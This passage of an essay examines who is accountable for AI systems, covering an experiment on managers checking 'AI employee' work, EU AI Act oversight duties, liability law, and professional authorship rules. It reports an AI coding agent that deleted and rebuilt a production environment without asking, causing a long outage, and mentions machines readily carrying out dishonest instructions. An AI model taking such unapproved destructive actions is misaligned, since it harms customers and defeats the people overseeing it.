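Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, studied what managers do before anyone has found a mistake. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

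About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in a given field, but the managers read one of three accounts of where they came from:

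- The manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

Afterwards the managers could ask for another reviewer. Almost all did so when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers also offered the choice with tickets at stake. Managers gained tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more than half. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else.

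Across the whole sample, the label made no clear difference to how well managers reviewed the documents or how often they asked for help. The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their charts. In the table, the figures for the "AI employee" label come from adding the estimated effect to the "AI tool" figure:

| Managers whose firms list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
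|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Flags that marked a real error | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for another reviewer, with a stake | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues summarise the first two rows with a score called F1, where *precision* is the share of flags that marked a real error and *recall* is the share of errors caught:

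F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average F1 score fell 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. Requests for a second review rose by 22 percentage points, a 44% increase over the original rate.

These figures come from a March draft that the researchers labelled preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a version published in July, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and again gives a drop of about 16%. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news item about a version with another subtitle, gives 17%. O'Donnell (2026) wrote in June, in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, that people caught 18% fewer errors.

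The difference may come from revisions or from the choice of measure. In the March draft, the share of errors caught fell by about 19%, slightly more than the F1 score did. A more important discrepancy is that O'Donnell presents the 18% as a finding about managers in general, although managers as a whole did almost equally well with all three labels in the draft.

The same research team, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, also leave out the subgroup in their public summary for the BCG Henderson Institute. They add that treating AI as an employee can erode professional identity and trust. In the March draft, the evidence on identity and trust consists of survey correlations. The experiment found no clear effect on job insecurity or on managers' wish to adopt AI.

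### How much can the subgroup show?

If managers from firms that list AI agents returned for the experiment at the same rate as the others, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. Results from groups that small can easily change in the next study. Researchers who split a sample in enough ways will also find a difference somewhere by chance.

The evidence is strongest for requests for a second review, where the label's effect differed between firms that list AI agents and firms that don't (p < 0.01). The evidence for the F1 score is weaker but still meets the usual standard (p < 0.05). Both shifts in accountability miss that standard and are significant only at the 10% level.

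Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment before it began. The public entry lists error detection, requests for further review, confidence and attitudes among the outcomes, but doesn't mention organisation charts or perceived accountability. The full analysis plan may cover both, but it isn't public, so readers can't yet be sure that the researchers had planned the comparison that produced their main result.

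The researchers do give a reason to expect this pattern. A made-up AI employee like ALEX-3 may seem like a gimmick to a manager who has never encountered one, whereas a manager whose firm lists AI agents can take it seriously. The researchers also checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or firm size could produce the same pattern. None did, though firm size produced part of it. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label raised the AI's share of accountability by about 5.5 points, while in larger firms the share hardly changed. Firms that list AI agents tend to be larger, so the shift in accountability may have less to do with listing AI agents than the researchers suggest.

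Firms were not randomly assigned to list AI agents on their charts, and those that do are unusual in several ways. Their managers were more likely to say that their organisation calls AI a teammate (51%, compared with 24% elsewhere), but also more likely to say that it calls AI a tool (76%, compared with 56%). Listing agents on the chart could be a sign of some other feature of these workplaces, such as routinely having several people check each document.

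The experiment also changed more than a word. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had *recently started* using the tool and had drafted the budgets with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, appeared on the chart and had done the drafting. People generally check a newcomer's work more closely than a six-month colleague's, and they may feel more responsible for their own draft than for somebody else's. Either tendency could explain part of the effect. But the human employee had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup didn't check his work any worse than the tool's.

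Requests for a second review may have risen because managers knew they had checked less well. Wiles gives a less charitable explanation, telling HCAMag that managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". But managers in the subgroup who read about an AI employee caught only about 30% of the errors on average, and the rules rewarded anyone who had caught fewer than half for asking for help. The draft reports that the share of managers in the subgroup who made the right choice by that standard rose by about 17 percentage points under the AI employee label.

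The label probably makes some managers check less well, though how much and why are quite uncertain. The average effect was close to zero, but an effect that occurs only in firms where people take the label seriously would produce that average, and those are the firms where it would matter. A second experiment that recruited only managers from firms with AI agents on their organization charts could settle much of this.

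### Why both results can be true

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human, while Wiles and colleagues, for their main result, compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People could easily hold themselves more responsible when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and also hold themselves less responsible for an AI employee than for an AI tool.

Wiles and colleagues' data also allow the first comparison, because one of their groups supervised a human. In firms that don't list AI agents, managers took about 4 points more accountability for an AI employee's documents than for a human employee's. Nyilasy and colleagues' studies found a difference in the same direction, though the 4-point difference is small enough to be chance. In firms that do list AI agents, managers took about 6 points less accountability for the AI employee's documents. The two papers may therefore conflict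 only in workplaces where an AI already has a formal position.

The tasks differed as well. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants imagined a job at a bank and knew that an audit had already found a mistake, whereas Wiles and colleagues' managers did something close to their real work and didn't know how many errors they had missed. A person who reads that her team discriminated against customers may feel she ought to admit fault, yet assume that whoever drafted a budget got the sums right when she has 20 minutes to approve it. What people say about responsibility after a failure doesn't reliably predict how carefully they work beforehand.

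Institutions could influence both. Wiles told HCAMag that if people called their spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually become convinced that Steve had made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that this happens at one manager's organisation, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Giving Kevin his own box and job description on an org chart lends official support to that way of talking.

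Neither paper tests the word "teammate" on its own. Nyilasy and colleagues described the AI as part of a team in every story that included one, so they can't tell how much that description mattered. Wiles and colleagues used "employee", which also implies that the manager supervises the AI. An officer who thinks of the agent as an equal might check its work even less than she would a subordinate's, or she might argue with it more.

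Observers in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies gave the human nearly two-thirds of the responsibility. Suppose the bank lists its agent on the lending desk's chart, and the loan officer comes to see the agent's files as the agent's work. If both results hold up, she would feel less accountable and catch fewer errors, while people outside the bank would blame her more than if she had worked with a colleague. The chart would then help make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

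### Giving the agent an owner

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner whom the organisation holds responsible if the agent does something wrong. This would take little effort and remove some of the confusion found in the Wharton survey. But People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* warns that naming an owner is the easy part, and that it achieves less than organisations think. A named owner has little control over an agent if they can't see why it acts as it does or change how it acts.

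How people give the agent its work also matters. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which people could earn more if a machine cheated on their behalf. People had the machine cheat more when they could train it with examples or set it a broad goal than when they had to spell out rules. With a goal, a person can get a dishonest result without asking for one. People didn't always make more dishonest requests of machines than of human helpers, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

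Vague goals can hide ordinary carelessness as well as deliberate cheating, and no one at the bank set out to cheat the translator. People Managing People gives the example of a manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster. She specifies the outcome and leaves the system to make every judgement about how to reach it. A bank does the same when it tells its agent to keep defaults low and process each file in under ten minutes. The agent can then refuse freelancers with uneven deposits without anyone at the bank having to write that rule or defend it.

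The officer is therefore the wrong owner for the agent, even though she works with it every day. The manager who sets its goals is a better choice because she can change them and find out whom they harm. The manager could also take the agent off the chart and tell officers that anything it drafts is their own draft, as managers in the "AI tool" group believed. Wiles and colleagues' results suggest this might help, but they didn't test what happens when a firm stops calling its AI an employee.

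## How do law and professional rules divide responsibility?

A bank can choose which manager is responsible for its AI agent, but the law determines who owes compensation or a fine when the agent's work harms someone. Lawmakers and courts in Europe and North America place legal duties on the people and firms that build and use AI systems, not on the systems themselves. The rules differ mainly in how they deal with a harm that nobody can explain.

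### What the EU asks of the developer and the bank

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The firm that develops such a system is its *provider*, and the firm that uses it is the *deployer*. The loan officer is probably neither, because the European Commission explains in guidance on another part of the Act that employees who work under a firm's instructions and control are not separate deployers. If the same holds for credit scoring, the duties fall on the bank, and a regulator would pursue the bank rather than the officer for a breach.

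Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider can meet that standard without making the model's arithmetic readable. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must also supply clear and comprehensive instructions. These must cover the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

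Figures for particular groups could have saved the translator's application. If the instructions had shown that the model was wrong about nearly half of self-employed applicants, the bank would have known to check their applications more carefully. But a developer who never measured this has nothing to report, and the words "when appropriate" let him argue that he didn't have to measure it.

The provider must also build the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

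Knowing about automation bias is a weak remedy for it when a bank officer still has only ten minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but an officer who is aware of it can't change the bank's time limit or its rule about written notes.

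The bank has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't list time among these requirements, but an officer whose manager marks her down for disagreeing arguably lacks authority and support. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the system, keep the system's logs, and suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

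Banks, however, need only comply with financial-services rules on internal governance to satisfy the duty to monitor the system. These rules mostly aim to keep banks financially sound, so a bank could comply while watching defaults closely and barely checking for wrongful refusals.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways a regulator could check whether human oversight works, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. An officer who confirms every recommendation would pass a checklist that asked only for an override button and attendance at a training session. An experiment with planted mistakes would show that the officer confirms those too.

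Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the translator can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank, as deployer, if it based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

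The law is less clear on whether the bank has to explain why the model gave her a bad score. "An officer considered your file together with a high risk score" arguably covers both the system's role and the main elements, but the translator would learn nothing from it about her deposits. A court might read the word "meaningful" as requiring more, but the bank may not have a faithful explanation to give.

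### Duties that mostly don't apply yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Lawmakers gave two main reasons: the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise them.

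Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't postpone it, so the translator appears to have had her right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The translator could reply that the Act already lists such systems by name, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to delay her right. Her reading fits the text of the Omnibus somewhat better, though she would need a court to agree.

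An exemption for older systems may matter more. For a high-risk system already on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. The developer could therefore keep selling the scoring model to other banks after 2027 without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank's system has no final deadline.

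The exemption creates a bad incentive, because a model stays outside the rules if its developer leaves it alone but may come under all of them if the developer redesigns it to treat freelancers fairly. Read literally, the exemption also frees the model from the right to an explanation, because it applies to the whole Act and not just the postponed chapter.

The Omnibus makes two smaller changes that affect the loan desk. Employers must now support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it. Firms may also now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This rule eases the difficulty Baum and colleagues raised about testing for bias without such data, but it doesn't require anyone to run the test.

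### What an applicant can ask for now

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help the translator more. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

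The bank will answer that an officer made the decision, so it wasn't solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened that argument in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

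In both cases one firm produced the score and another used it, so a bank that runs its own system could try to argue that the rulings don't apply to it. If they do apply, the translator's right under the GDPR is strongest when the officer confirms everything the system recommends. The right is weaker when the officer reviews each file properly, because the decision is then really hers. Article 86 would fill that gap, since it covers decisions people make with the help of a system's output.

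The United States has a more specific rule for lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the main reasons, at least when the applicant asks. The reasons must be specific, so saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. A US bank that couldn't extract reasons from its model would have to find them another way or stop using it. The translator would get a reason, but it might not be the one that produced her score, just as a language model's trace might not show how it reached its answer.

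People also often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium.

### Moving the burden of proof to the producer

People who sue over a faulty product normally have to prove what was wrong with it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products moves some of that difficulty to the producer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and producers can be liable for a defect even if they were careful. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

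The claimant must still prove three things, which the legal publisher Chambers lists as a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. The directive makes it easier to prove the defect and the causal link, but not the damage. Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends far too much chemotherapy, and the injured patient can't find out why. Her claim against the software's producer could go like this:

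1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as her treatment record and a specialist's opinion that the dose was too high.
2. The court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If he fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If he does disclose it, but the technology is so complex that proving her case is still excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
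5. The producer can try to rebut either presumption.

Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists the disclosure duties and the presumptions among the main changes. The fourth step deals with opacity most directly. Previously, a patient might have lost because he couldn't show what had happened inside the software, but now the producer can lose because he has to rebut a presumption about a model that he can't fully explain either. The software's good general record would help the producer, but it wouldn't show that this patient's dose was right.

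The burden of proof doesn't move entirely to the producer, because the patient still has to show that the claim is "likely". The producer can also usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. But the producer can't avoid liability just by saying that the product kept learning after it was sold. Courts have to consider that ability to learn when deciding whether the product was defective, so the maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could be liable if the lift learned to close its doors on people.

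He wouldn't be liable for the executive's missed meeting. The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so the translator couldn't claim under it even if the bank had bought its system after December 2026.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the translator. It covered claims based on fault, and would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's fault had caused an AI system's output. She would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The EU has withdrawn the proposal (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*), so she has to rely on national law, or on data protection law if the bank broke it.

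### "The AI did it"

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.

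Medsker and Virmani report that Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for what the website told customers.

The decision is narrow. The tribunal found Air Canada liable because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't hold that a firm must pay for whatever its software writes. The ruling was on a small claim, so it doesn't bind other courts. Anyone could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the policy, so the tribunal didn't need to consider opacity or an error that nobody could have found.

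The chatbot in Moffatt's case misstated a refund rule, not its own abilities, so the case does not establish, as Medsker and Virmani claim, that inaccurate claims about a system's capabilities can be negligent misrepresentation. They are more convincing when they say that Moffatt was lucky in his circumstances. He had suffered a clear loss with a single cause, and a tribunal was available to hear him.

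A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has barred the same excuse since January 2026. A person or firm sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute gives the injured person no new ground for suing, and it doesn't divide the loss between the developer and the user. A Californian bank couldn't defend itself by saying that its model had decided by itself, but it could argue that no one could have predicted how the model would treat freelancers. That argument is close to Matthias's third premise.

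A company can attribute an outage caused by its AI agent to human error, as in an incident that Medsker and Virmani describe. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in one of the company's cloud services. It deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been broader than they should have been.

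Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure, but this can't be quite right, since they recommend narrower permissions to prevent such failures. A better objection is that Amazon's explanation blames the engineer and leaves out whoever let an agent work with those permissions. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended that rule to agents. A statute like California's wouldn't bar Amazon's explanation, because the explanation blames a person rather than the machine. The statute might even encourage companies to blame the nearest person, since they could no longer blame the machine.

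### A radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Whether a professional was careless is often a question for a jury. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how AI affects the answer in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. Some participants read that he had worked without AI, some that an AI had missed the problem too, and some that an AI had flagged it. They then judged whether he had met his duty of care. The table gives the rounded share who sided with the patient:

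| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |

The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 14 to 17 percentage points higher when he overruled an AI that turned out to be right than when he worked alone. An AI that made the same mistake as he did didn't clearly protect him, since the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. In two further versions, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient.

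Real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case with one another, so these figures don't predict verdicts. But they do suggest that radiologists have an incentive to follow AI alerts. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses an alert, there is a record that the AI found what he missed. If he follows a false alert, the patient has an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which seems less likely to end in a lawsuit. Following every alert is safest for him, but it means he corrects none of the AI's false alarms.

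Some of the extra blame may be deserved, because an alert is a reason to look at the scan again, and a radiologist who doesn't has less excuse than one who had no warning. But if nine alerts in ten are false, a radiologist who looks again, sees nothing and dismisses the alert has acted reasonably. Jurors can't judge that without knowing the false-alarm rate, so a hospital that wants independent judgement from its radiologists should record that rate and let the radiologists' lawyers use it.

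The incentive at the bank is even more one-sided. If the officer approves a loan against the system's advice and the borrower defaults, the log shows that she overruled a correct warning. If she refuses a good applicant on the system's advice, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

### Why journals don't accept AI authors

When researchers began to name ChatGPT as a co-author, scientific journals had to decide whether an AI could be a teammate that shares responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ruled out AI authorship in 2023. It requires every author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A good research agent may do much of what the first two conditions require, but the committee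 excludes AI because an AI can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position that year. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

Under these rules, the human authors are responsible for everything the AI contributed. The same arrangement would be less fair to the loan officer. Authors can check whether the references exist and rerun the analysis before they submit, so they don't need to know how a language model produced a sentence. They also choose whether to use the AI and decide when the paper is ready. The loan officer can't check the forecast, and she didn't choose the system or the deadline.

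In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University held an online conference, Agents4Science, that took the opposite approach to authorship. AI systems were the primary authors and also reviewed the papers, while people could be co-authors. The conference accepted 48 papers. Listing the AI first shows who did most of the work, which may be unclear in a journal that bars AI authors. But authorship also identifies who is responsible for a paper, and if one of these papers turned out to contain invented data, a reader would need a person to contact.

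Journals could list what the AI did in a statement of contributions and reserve authorship for people who accept responsibility. The bank's records could likewise show that the agent drafted a letter without implying that the agent is responsible for it.

### Compensation without blame

Suppose the translator sues the bank in an EU country. She might claim the extra interest she paid to borrow elsewhere. She would probably have to show that the bank was careless, and her best argument is that it never tested the system on self-employed applicants. The court could have used the duties in the AI Act as a benchmark for what a careful bank does, but the bank can reply that they didn't apply when it refused her and may never apply to this model. She could well get an explanation but no compensation.

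Even if she won, a critic could say that the court had decided only who pays. A producer may have to compensate a patient under the product directive even if nobody did anything wrong. An insurer may pay without anyone at the firm learning the patient's name. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812 but did not find that any particular person at Air Canada had wronged him.

Liability doesn't establish blame, as the critic says, but legal duties affect who is to blame by changing what people ought to know. Once a developer has to report how a model performs for particular groups, a manager who ignores a terrible figure for the self-employed can't plead ignorance. Without that duty, she may never see the figure. By postponing the rule, the EU has therefore made it easier for people to be ignorant through no fault of their own.

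The law can also require part of answerability. If the translator has a right to an explanation, someone at the bank has to give her one. But the law can't make the explanation sincere, and fear of liability may discourage sincerity. Under the Apology Act in British Columbia, where Moffatt brought his claim, an apology doesn't count as an admission of fault. That removes one reason for a firm to stay silent, but it doesn't make the firm want to apologise.

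If everyone took reasonable care, there may be no one for the law to blame. Making producers pay would still give them a reason to look for faults, which is one of the two reasons Baum and colleagues give for wanting someone to be responsible. Their other reason is justice for the victim, which is harder to achieve with money alone, but a court can't achieve it by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it.

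It is worse when somebody deserves blame but the legal record names someone else. Medsker and Virmani argue that firms often use a required human review as a "liability shield" that gives them both a legal defence and a person to blame. They want reviewers to have reasons, time and a power to refuse that the software enforces. The loan officer has only the power to refuse. If her signature is enough to show that the bank complied with the rules, the record will describe the loan refusal as her decision, and nobody will have a reason to ask who limited her to ten minutes.
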